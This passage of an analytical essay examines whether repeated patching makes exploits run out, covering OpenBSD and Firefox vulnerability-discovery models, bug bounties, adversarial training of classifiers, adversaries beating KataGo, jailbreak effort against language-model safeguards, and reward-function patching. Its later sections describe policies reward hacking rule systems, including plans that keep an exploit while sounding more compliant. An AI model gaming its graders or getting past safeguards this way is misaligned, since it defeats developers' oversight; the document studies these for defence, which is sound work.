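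Ozment and Schechter also did not correct for effort, because they lacked the data. Their count of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, which is equally consistent with a steady yield per hour of searching and a falling one. If people had spent 10,000 hours searching in the first half and 4,800 in the second, they would have found about 5.8 vulnerabilities per 1,000 hours in both halves. If the hours had doubled instead, the yield per hour would have fallen by about three quarters.

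Nor does a fall in foundational vulnerabilities mean that users had far fewer vulnerabilities to worry about. Ozment and Schechter list each vulnerability by the version in which it appeared and the version in which it was repaired. Grouping their counts by six-month release period gives:

| | First seven periods | Last eight periods |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational vulnerabilities per period | 7.9 | 4.0 |
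| Vulnerabilities in newer code per period | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| All vulnerabilities per period | 10.4 | 8.4 |

Foundational reports fell by almost half, but total reports fell by only about a fifth, because the developers kept adding code that had vulnerabilities. Part of the rise in the second row was inevitable because there was no newer code at the start. This is a real example of the refilling pool described in the previous section. Version 2.4 changed or added only 0.4 million lines, compared with 10.1 million in the foundation version, but that code had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 in the foundation version. Version 2.4 introduced software for encryption and key exchange, and Ozment and Schechter suspect that such code attracts more searchers.

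The count could overstate or understate how much OpenBSD's security improved. OpenBSD includes software from other organizations, which sometimes release one patch for several flaws. Ozment and Schechter counted each such patch as a single vulnerability, which could make the decline look faster than it was. But the developers also added protections that made some vulnerabilities less harmful without removing them, and the count doesn't reflect that.

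The later data are close to Ozment's earlier forecast. As of May 2002, his best model gave an expected wait of 42.5 days for the next vulnerability. *Milk or Wine* counts 29 foundational vulnerabilities found over the next three and a half years, or about one every 44 days. The two studies start from slightly different versions, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that a growth curve can forecast discoveries in old code for a few years if the searching continues much as before.

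### What the next vulnerability costs

Ozment and Schechter also tried seven growth models, and only one passed their tests. In this model, Musa's logarithmic model, the failure intensity falls as

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + at)

where λ₀ is the initial intensity and a determines how quickly it falls. For OpenBSD, the estimated intensity was 0.051 reports a day at the start, or one every 20 days, and 0.024 at the end, or one every 42 days. This makes a about 0.00041 per day.

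Under the Goel-Okumoto model, every halving of the intensity takes the same time. Under the logarithmic model, each takes twice as long as the last. With the OpenBSD figures, the first takes about 7 years, the second 13 and the third 27. The expected total number of discoveries is

m(t) = (λ₀/a) ln(1 + at)

and it never levels off. Ozment and Schechter report the model's estimate that searchers had found 67.6 percent of the foundational vulnerabilities. That figure is hard to interpret, because in its standard form the model has no finite total to take a percentage of.

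One would expect a logarithmic curve if vulnerabilities vary enormously in how hard they are to find. Suppose a fuzzer is testing a program in which a random input triggers one fault once in a million times, a second once in ten million, a third once in a hundred million, and so on, so that each fault takes ten times as long to find as the last. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer needs on average about 17 minutes to find the first, 3 hours for the second, 28 hours for the third, 12 days for the fourth and nearly 4 months for the fifth.

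Adding computers shortens the time needed to find known faults again in proportion to the number of machines, but it yields few new faults. With ten machines, the tester finds each known fault ten times sooner, yet in any fixed period she can expect to find only about one more fault than with one machine. To find another in the same period, she needs a hundred machines. The number of machines needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of additional faults.

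This is one of the stronger reasons to expect discovery to converge, meaning that the next exploit takes more effort to find. The reason holds only while the searcher keeps the same method. A real fuzzer also adapts to its results, as Böhme's did when its coverage jumped, so the steps may be less regular than in the example.

### S-shaped curves and their forecasts

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for the total number of vulnerabilities reported by a given time. The simplest one in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) is a straight line, in which discoveries never slow down. The computer scientists Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If y is the number found so far and B is the eventual total, the rate of discovery is

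dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

The factor B − y represents the vulnerabilities that remain, as in the Goel-Okumoto model. The factor y makes discovery speed up at first. Alhazmi and Malaiya explain the shape of the curve partly by the number of users, which is small when a product is new, grows as it becomes popular, and shrinks when people switch to something else.

Under that explanation, discoveries may level off at the top of the curve either because people lose interest in the product or because its vulnerabilities run out.

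S-shaped growth in vulnerability counts is well established. *The sigmoidal growth of operating system security vulnerabilities* fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to vulnerability data for 69 Microsoft and Red Hat operating system products. The results supported S-shaped growth, but the paper calls the connection to reliability ambiguous.

Forecasting is harder than fitting because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much the same whether the final total is high or low. Suppose two products each start with 10 known vulnerabilities and an early growth rate of about 10 percent a month, but one will end with 200 vulnerabilities and the other with 400. After a year, the model gives about 30 for the first and 31 for the second. Ordinary random variation would hide that difference, even though the second product has about twice as many vulnerabilities left to find.

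Colorado State University (2006), where the model was developed, listed three of the model's successes. In 2005, the model predicted that the number of vulnerabilities in Windows XP would grow rapidly, and the count had since risen from 88 to 173. It predicted very few new ones in Red Hat Linux 6.2, and the count had stayed at 117. For Windows 2000, it predicted an eventual total between 294 and 410 when the count was 172, and the count had since reached 250.

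None of these is a demanding test. "Rapid growth" is too vague to check against a number, and the Windows 2000 range was wide and the count had not yet reached it. Red Hat 6.2 was at least six years old by then and newer versions had replaced it, so people had little reason to search it for bugs. It is also the only system to which Rescorla had managed to fit his curves, and according to Ozment and Schechter, he had noted confounding factors there. A growth model is most likely to look successful on an old release that people have largely stopped using, whether or not its bugs have run out.

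Alhazmi and Malaiya also formally tested their predictions on Windows 2000, Windows XP and Red Hat 7.1. Ozment reports that they were satisfied with the results, especially when they constrained the eventual total using vulnerabilities per line of code in earlier versions. The constraint is a sensible remedy for the difficulty with early forecasts, but it assumes that developers make mistakes at the same rate as before and that searchers look equally hard.

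*Vulnerability prediction capability* later compared nine discovery models with a neural network on four operating systems and four web browsers, and the neural network's predictions were more accurate for all eight. The network extrapolates from the pattern of past reports and has no parameter for the vulnerabilities that remain, so even with a very accurate forecast of next year's reports, an owner may not know how many vulnerabilities are left.

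### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of them found after the period that Ozment and Schechter covered. The rate was about 20 a year until late 2005 and about 8 a year afterwards. These figures include vulnerabilities in new code, so the fall is more impressive than the fall in foundational vulnerabilities alone, though the amount of searching is again unknown.

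Shi and colleagues' main measure was vulnerability density rather than reports per year. They estimated how many vulnerabilities each OpenBSD release contained per million lines of code, counting every vulnerability later found in it. By this measure OpenBSD improved almost continuously, mostly through patches to code inherited from earlier releases. The density of vulnerabilities in newly added code went up and down without a clear trend, and they concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

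The most recent part of such a trend can mislead, because searchers haven't had time to find all the vulnerabilities in new releases. Suppose developers add 10 vulnerabilities a year and searchers find each one exactly four years later, so the code always contains 40. A researcher looking back from 2020 will count 40 in the 2016 release, 30 in the 2017 release, 20 in the 2018 release and 10 in the 2019 release, although the true number hasn't changed. Shi and colleagues recognize this problem, and a tenth of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities they studied had lasted more than 7 years before a patch. This delay can't explain a decline that began 20 years earlier, but it could explain a good part of the decline in the last few years.

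The same problem affects the finding that searchers had become quicker. The median buffer overflow (a mistake that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory) lasted 1,073 days if it entered OpenBSD before 2011 and 603 days if it entered later. Better tools may explain some of this. But the data end in 2020, so they can include a ten-year lifetime for a vulnerability from 2002 and not for one from 2012.

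Firefox, the web browser, had far more vulnerabilities than OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 from releases between 2011 and 2020, about 180 a year. For most of Firefox's first nine years, its vulnerability density was almost ten times that of OpenBSD at the same age, though it started higher and fell faster. Firefox vulnerabilities lasted 549 days on average, compared with 1,227 for OpenBSD.

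### What bounties add to the search

Shi and colleagues credit Firefox's bug bounty programme with the large number of vulnerabilities found and fixed after each release. This is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the bounty from that of other differences. Firefox also had more users, a larger community of developers and several test versions before each stable release. To isolate the bounty's effect, one would need to compare periods or parts of Firefox with different rewards.

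The size of the workforce also matters for repairs. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in the vulnerability fixes for several programs, including 292 reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox. If vulnerabilities were becoming fewer and harder to fix, fixes should have become rarer. They found that the number of people committing fixes to Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more known vulnerabilities may have drawn in more people. Either way, the number of fixes alone would be a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities remained.

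Discoveries seem to slow down less in bounty programmes than in OpenBSD's foundational code. Under the logarithmic model, extending the period from 7.5 years to 75 would multiply OpenBSD's total discoveries by about 3.3. On Maillart and colleagues' curve, running a bounty programme ten times as long would multiply its total by about four. The comparison is loose because companies that run bounties usually keep changing their software, which adds new bugs for hunters to find.

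Payments could help fill in the missing data on effort. Schechter had earlier proposed a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, whose prices would approximate the labor cost of finding one. Suppose a company has to raise its reward from $5,000 to $15,000 to keep receiving 10 reports a month. If hunters value their time at $100 an hour and just break even, finding each bug now takes 150 hours instead of 50, even though the number of reports hasn't changed.

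Prices can also rise for reasons other than a shortage of bugs. A company may pay more because a rival has raised its rewards, because criminals are offering more, or because a breach would now be more expensive. Some prices are also secret. When Ozment and Schechter wrote, several organizations were already buying vulnerabilities without publishing their prices. The response to a higher price may even show that bugs were plentiful all along, as it did at Google.

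Duplicate reports can help estimate how many vulnerabilities exist, but most counts leave them out. If two teams search independently and each finds 40 vulnerabilities, 10 of which are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 40 × 40/10, or 160. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. A rising share of duplicates is therefore some evidence that a bounty programme is running short of bugs.

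The estimate can be far too low if some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 15 easy vulnerabilities and 1,000 hard ones, and each team finds all the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. The teams will have about 16 in common, nearly all of them easy, and the formula will give a total of about 100 instead of 1,015. Rescorla thought the real situation might be similar, with some vulnerabilities obvious enough for several people to find and a large remainder still mostly undiscovered.

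### Old code and new searchers

OpenBSD's history gives some support to this view. Before version 2.2, its developers carried out an extensive security audit and silently repaired numerous vulnerabilities. Searchers then found the 87 foundational vulnerabilities of *Milk or Wine* in the audited code over seven and a half years. Rescorla gives the similar example of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, which had several vulnerabilities from the original SSH code that had survived audits by the OpenSSH team.

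Discoveries can also slow down for a while and then pick up again. Shi and colleagues found that searchers discovered few OpenBSD vulnerabilities during a period ending in May 2013, so the number still undiscovered stopped falling steadily. An analyst in early 2013 could easily have taken the low count as a sign that the code had few vulnerabilities left. A later release, version 5.6, interrupted the long decline in vulnerability density. Its new code contained nine vulnerabilities, and searchers found six more in its inherited code.

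A faster searcher could produce a much larger surge from the same code. At the end of 2005, discoveries of OpenBSD's foundational vulnerabilities seemed to be slowing, and their logarithmic curve gives 8 or 9 for the next year. If searching had suddenly become ten times as productive, through more people, better fuzzers or AI models, the curve would give about 66 in the first year, 43 in the second and 32 in the third. The first year would bring three quarters as many discoveries as the previous seven and a half years.

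In this calculation, the old growth curve still holds when plotted against effort instead of time. The surge ends, and each discovery takes more effort than the last. An owner could have predicted this from measurements of effort, but not from the dates of reports alone.

A searcher who uses a different method is harder to account for, because the method changes which vulnerabilities are easy to find. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 random inputs a second needs about 32 years on average to hit a fault triggered by one input in a trillion, but someone reading the code might recognize the mistake in an afternoon.

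## Whether repeated red-teaming makes AI models harder to break

Unlike vulnerability databases, red-teaming experiments can record how many attempts or hours attackers spend. Experimenters also choose the attackers and decide when to repair the model, so they can tell whether it has become harder to break or the attackers have just stopped trying. Developers usually repair the model with adversarial training, which means collecting inputs it handles wrongly and training it further on them. They then attack the new version.

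### Twenty rounds with crowdworkers

Early studies stopped after one to three rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Their model read a paragraph and judged whether a claim followed from it. Crowdworkers tried to write claims that the model would misjudge but people would not, earning a bonus for each success. In the final round, one worker fooled the model with the claim that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which followed from the paragraph. Each round took about a day and produced 550 claims. Other workers checked the claims, and the researchers then trained the model on everything collected so far.

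The share of claims that fooled the model fell over the rounds. Other workers attacked a copy of the model that never changed, and their success rate stayed roughly constant. This comparison, which bug bounty records lack, makes it fairly clear that the repairs caused the decline. The later claims also had more complicated grammar, so workers may have spent longer on each one. If they did, successes per hour fell even faster than successes per claim.

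Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on about 1,000 claims that experts had written without a model to attack. It made 26 percent fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary claims written by workers. For the first four rounds, however, the model trained on ordinary claims was more accurate, so a shorter study could have concluded that the attacks were a waste of effort.

Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off. Their best model judged 84.4 percent of the experts' claims correctly, compared with 93.2 percent for people, so it made more than twice as many errors as they did. By then it had trained on about 700 claims for each of only ten paragraphs. On two tests built from other texts, it did about as well as before the first round.

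### Three rounds that doubled the attackers' time

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, directly measured the effort needed to break a model. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, they built a system that continued short stories, with a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. They attacked and retrained the classifier three times. Contractors wrote the first set of failures by hand, the language model GPT-3 reworded those failures for the second, and contractors with an editing tool produced the third.

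The researchers then timed contractors as they attacked the original classifier and the final one. The average time to find one failure, with 95 percent confidence intervals, was:

| Attackers | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

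In both cases, training roughly doubled the time attackers took to find each failure. The time per failure also doubled in a larger run with the tool, in which each contractor received a random classifier every day without knowing which one.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the attackers' tools, since one editing tool offset most of the gain from three rounds of training. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the final classifier, only six minutes more than a contractor without it had needed to beat the original.

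The repairs seem to have created few new faults. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of those faults had been there from the start. This gives some hope that the failures will run out.

Ordinary use would not have revealed the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 100,000 story continuations without trying to fool the classifier, and 2,447 of them contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and so did the final one. An engineer who tested only with the operational profile would have reported no reliability growth, and also a very low failure rate for a system that a contractor could defeat in under half an hour. (The two figures don't describe exactly the same filter. For the ordinary test, the researchers set a much stricter cutoff than the one the contractors had to beat.)

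The remaining failures looked milder, but this too depended on who was attacking. In a sample of ten failures of the original classifier, the worst involved a character who had lost a hand. For the final classifier, the worst was a sentence implying that a character's father had died. When Redwood's own researchers attacked, they tried different ideas than the contractors had and found more direct injuries.

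### KataGo's developer patches and new adversaries win

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, and it won 97 percent of their games. The adversary lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

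Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied whether this weakness could be repaired. They chose Go because it seemed like an easy case. The program is superhuman, an attacker can make only legal moves, and human players can quickly learn to avoid the trap. In their tests, an adversary could query KataGo's network without limit but could not see its weights.

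KataGo's developer had already begun a repair. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games started from positions like those in the attack. This share was 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but researchers kept training new ones, each starting from an earlier adversary:

| KataGo version | Practice against the attack | Extra training for the new adversary | Adversary's total computation, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
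|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 9% | 75% |

A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. The win rates are for games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits, or steps of look-ahead search, per move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

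The new adversaries' win rate fell after the first repair and then rose again, while the extra training they needed decreased. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary of December 2023 trained slowly because of a drawn-out training schedule and bad luck, and the later adversaries had a good starting point. The figures therefore don't show that patching made KataGo easier to beat, but nor do they show attacks becoming scarce or taking more compute to find.

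In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two recent adversaries to its training. By May, one adversary's win rate had dropped from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the other's had dropped from 91 percent to zero in 200 games. But the new adversary won 75 percent of its games against the same version, and 56 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Retesting only the two earlier adversaries would have wrongly suggested that the repair was almost complete.

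One of the two patched attacks exploited a blind spot unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, although it did less well when KataGo searched more. An adversary that started from a ring attack might never have found it.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own series of nine rounds. In each, a copy of KataGo (the defender) played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the retrained defender, which used more search each time the adversary began to win regularly. The highest search level an adversary reached therefore roughly indicates how well its attack worked.

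| Round | Repair, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Highest search level reached, in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

After eight rounds, this looked a lot like convergence. The round 5 adversary had trained more than three times as long as the first one but had reached a search level of only 32. The researchers kept some of the later attacks short, which explains part of the decline, but they did so because they no longer expected these attacks to get far.

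In round 9, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary for longer, and it beat the final defender in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. It also beat every earlier defender, including those that had held off the adversaries trained against them in rounds 5, 6 and 8. Tseng and colleagues think those three adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the last one, so the apparent convergence was mostly due to weak attackers.

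The researchers then trained two more adversaries that had no access to the earlier defenders. At 512 visits, these adversaries won 81 and 91 percent of their games against the final defender. Training them took about 5 and 9 percent of the computation used to train that defender. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4 and 5 percent. The original adversary had won 97 percent at that level against the unrepaired KataGo, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it searched deeply.

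*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, says that the new attacks took more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That is fair for deep search, but at 256 visits one of the two new adversaries was winning over 60 percent of its games after 500 GPU-days, which is less computation than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

Nobody knows whether more training would have helped these adversaries at 4,096 visits. Their progress had stalled, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The fuzzer in Böhme's study also made sudden progress after its coverage seemed to level off.

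Nine rounds of practice against strange opponents made KataGo worse at normal Go. With equal search, the unrepaired version won 66 percent of its games against the final defender.

KataGo's extensive practice did not carry over to the next attack because it learned to handle each version without learning the general idea. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. To a human, these were all the same trick, and Tseng and colleagues say that somebody who could beat one version could almost certainly beat them all. Each repair stopped only one attack or a few similar ones, but it needed to stop the whole family of attacks.

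Tseng and colleagues still see some hope because defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The researchers suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. To build that collection, defenders would need a way to find varied attacks with much less compute.

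### A different kind of network

A redesign might remove a whole family of exploits at once, and Tseng and colleagues tested one by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and its developer had suggested that this was why it misjudged large rings. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against the new program. After about 400 more GPU-days, an updated adversary won 78 percent, even at 65,536 visits. The type of network was apparently not the main cause. The researchers now suspect training by self-play, which does little to steer a program toward positions that it and its copy both misjudge.

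Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs. It lowered the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, they measured this on 24 existing games by the original adversary, and KataGo's patched versions had also done very well against old adversaries. The result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. When Tseng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their study in April 2025, they still concluded that no defence they tested withstood attacks adapted to it.

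### The hours it takes to defeat a language model's safeguards

For language models, the corresponding attack is a jailbreak, a way to make a model answer requests that its developers have trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new one for each request.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards for several generations of models and has worked with developers to improve them. The institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For requests related to biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations.

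This is good evidence for one of the four meanings of convergence, that the next exploit takes more effort to find, and direct evidence against the claim that no reachable exploit remains. The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models and one kind of request, and AISI says effort is rising only for certain models and categories. The UK government's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies. The two models may also have differed in many ways besides their safeguards. But if the same experts attacked both, they had six more months of experience by the second attempt, so the figure could understate the improvement.

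Anthropic has tried to measure effort on a larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, run with HackerOne. The bounty tested classifiers trained to recognize dangerous requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find one approach that would get detailed answers to ten target questions, and the developers told them how the system was built.

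The bounty was a better test than repeating old attacks because participants could try whatever they liked, whereas the classifiers had been trained on jailbreaks produced by automated attackers. The paper estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours, but the estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers checked it against a survey of active participants.

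The paper presents the result as a successful defence over thousands of hours. If 4,720 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, one could be 95 percent confident that similar people would find fewer than one per 1,600 hours. That would be a large improvement on a safeguard that fails within minutes. But the calculation treats every hour as equally productive, whoever spends it.

Comparing one generation of safeguards with the next is harder still, because the tests change too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) largely follows the earlier protocol but has eight target questions instead of ten. It counts red-teaming queries only from users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of requests, because the others may not be attacking the system. Participants also report how long each jailbreak took to develop. These self-reported times are imprecise, but unlike a total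 for the whole bounty, they show how much effort each exploit took.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

Human red-teamers are too slow to run hundreds of rounds of attack and defense. *GPT-Red* (2026) automates the cycle by training an attacking model and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacks are prompt injections, in which text planted by an attacker replaces the instructions a model should follow. The defenders' resistance, measured on held-out evaluations, rose almost continuously during training. Defenders that faced a trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

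This is the most favorable result on repeated attack and repair. It addresses the bottleneck in the KataGo experiment, where finding a new attack took far longer than repairing the weakness it exposed. The variety of opponents seems to matter. When the researchers trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, it learned mainly to beat that defender, did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. The weak adversaries in the middle rounds of the KataGo series may have had the same problem.

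Held-out evaluations are evidence that the defenders learned more than the particular attacks used in training. But these evaluations differ from training a new attacker for a long time against the finished defender. KataGo's ninth defender would have scored very well against the eight earlier adversaries, but the next adversary, trained after the repairs were complete, beat it.

### Whether a higher cost of attack is enough

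These results support the skeptical view that repeatedly red-teamed defences look converged only against the attackers that helped to build them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that two language-model defences let through as few as 1 percent of attacks on a fixed test, but more than 95 percent once the attackers adapted to them. A policy that trains on a patched reward function is in the same position as those attackers, because its search begins after the patch is in place.

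Even a newly trained attacker can be too weak if nobody has tuned it to the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared the attacker settings that did the most damage to each of several defended policies and found that settings that worked against one defence often failed against others. It therefore tested each policy against 2,328 attackers, whereas some earlier work had used as few as 30. A developer who reuses the attackers from the previous round may overestimate the model's robustness.

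Even on the skeptical reading, the repairs achieved something. Wallace and colleagues' model improved on claims that its attackers had not written, and Ziegler and colleagues' contractors needed twice as long to break theirs. KataGo, when using deep search, became much harder to beat for adversaries that had not followed the whole series of versions. Real attackers have limited time and money, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop many people who would have spent ten minutes.

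The analogy with locks fails when one person can find an attack that others can reuse. Once the adversaries had discovered the KataGo attacks, a human expert reproduced several of them by hand, without using GPU time. If an expert takes six hours and 40 minutes to find a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the search time averages 24 seconds per person.

The benefit of making exploits take longer to find therefore depends on how quickly developers notice and block them. If developers block each universal jailbreak within a day, and each new one takes as long to find as the last, an attacker who wants constant access needs about 2,400 hours of expert work a year, which is more than a full-time job. If developers take three months, she needs about 27 hours, even though the safeguard is just as hard to break. An attacker who wants only one answer, or who keeps her jailbreak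 secret, gains even more from a slow response.

Expert hours are also an unstable measure of how hard a model is to break, because they depend on the experts' tools. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a simple editing tool from 2022 cut the contractors' time by 35 percent against the original classifier and 41 percent against the final one. A 40-fold increase in the time human experts need is therefore weak evidence of how long an automated attacker would need to break the same safeguard.

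## What happens when reward functions and test environments are patched repeatedly

A policy in training earns its reward from a grader, which may be a formula, a set of tests, or a list of criteria that another model applies. Developers who patch the grader are defending it against the policy they are training. In 2026 several research groups patched graders repeatedly to see whether the exploits would run out. One group closed every exploit it could find on two benchmarks within three rounds. Two others were still finding new exploits when they stopped.

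### Training on rules that keep changing

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used written regulations as reward functions. Tax codes and airline contracts set out what earns money and what brings a penalty, but often fail to capture what their writers intended. The researchers built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32, they took real rules, such as those on insider trading or bankruptcy, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those systems to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

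In each system, the policy receives the rules and the scoring and writes a plan, but it has no access to the simulation's workings. A second model, the simulator, determines which actions the plan involves and scores them. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, a model writes a rule to forbid it, which is included in the policy's next prompt. The policy, a version of the open model Qwen3, wrote six plans per round for ten rounds, and training adjusted its weights after each round. Its instructions were to get a high score and didn't mention loopholes.

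Liu and colleagues then measured how many of the missing amendments targeted a loophole that the plans had used. They gave three other methods, none of which changes the model's weights, the same budget of 60 plans:

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with a growing list of patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Prompting, with a growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
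| Evolutionary search, which combines and varies good plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| 60 plans at once, with no new patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |

On the real rules, the untrained model did worse when it saw the patches accumulate than when it wrote all its plans at once. Reading about closed loopholes apparently didn't help it find many new ones, whereas training did.

Training gave no such advantage on the other two sets, and in the invented worlds the trained model scored more than eight points below the untrained model's 60 plans. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these systems has one main planted loophole, so a search soon runs out of things to find. That would explain equal scores, but not the trained model's lower score in the invented worlds.

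The 61.25 percent is also less surprising because the real loopholes are all publicly documented. The model's pretraining data probably described many of them, and it matched more than half of the amendments without any further training. The measure also favors broad plans. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten real amendments by combining "hidden city" tickets (the traveler gets off at a connecting stop because the longer trip is cheaper) with carry-on luggage, a comparison of fuel surcharges, and advice to keep frequent flyer accounts off the booking. The model that judged these matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may credit broad plans with too many matches.

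### A hundred rounds of patches

Ten rounds are too few to show whether loopholes run out, so Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds on five of the real rule systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
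| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The highest score came in the first half of all five runs, and within the first dozen or so rounds in three of them. But the policy kept finding loopholes through all 100 rounds, 219 in total. Discovery had therefore converged in the sense that the best remaining exploit was worth less than earlier ones, but reachable exploits still remained.

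In the last round, none of the policy's plans passed in four of the five systems, presumably because the patches by then ruled out most of what it wrote. In the fifth, the airline system, only 17 percent passed. These low rates are weak evidence that the loopholes were nearly exhausted, because 17 percent is still one plan in six and the batch was small. Liu and colleagues also found that later, low-scoring plans often kept the original exploit and only sounded more compliant.

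The reward in this experiment encouraged the policy to keep searching. A plan that broke a patch received no reward, while a valid plan received 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank among the six plans in its batch. The top plan could receive 2 if it set a record and 1.5 if it didn't. An ordinary reward function gives the same reward for a given score whether or not it is a record, so this policy had more to gain from novelty than most.

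The record bonus can't explain most of the later discoveries, though. Once a run had reached its highest score, no later plan should have earned the bonus, and the airline system reached its highest score in the first batch. After that, the ranking probably kept the search going, because it rewarded the best valid plan in each batch, however poor its score.

### Patches to wording and patches to mechanism

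The patches better explain why the loopholes didn't run out. Each patch was a sentence written by a model, and the simulator's payoffs stayed the same. Liu and colleagues found that many patches covered only the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism in place. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the policy adapted its plans to the new wording and kept using the same mechanism. Some of the 219 loopholes are therefore probably variants of one another, like the ring attacks on KataGo.

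Suppose a company pays its support staff for every complaint they close, and the staff start splitting each complaint into five. The company could forbid "splitting complaints", which is a patch to the wording. Staff might then open four "follow-up" cases instead. If the company instead pays for each customer whose problem is solved, neither trick earns anything extra. This second patch changes the mechanism, because it changes what staff are paid for.

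Larger penalties didn't stop the search either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by as much as 20, the policy took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. They also tried several changes to the training method on three of the systems. The most effective change made the policy's outputs less random, which reduced the share of amendments it matched from 70 to 57 percent. The policy explored less, but the loopholes were as profitable as before.

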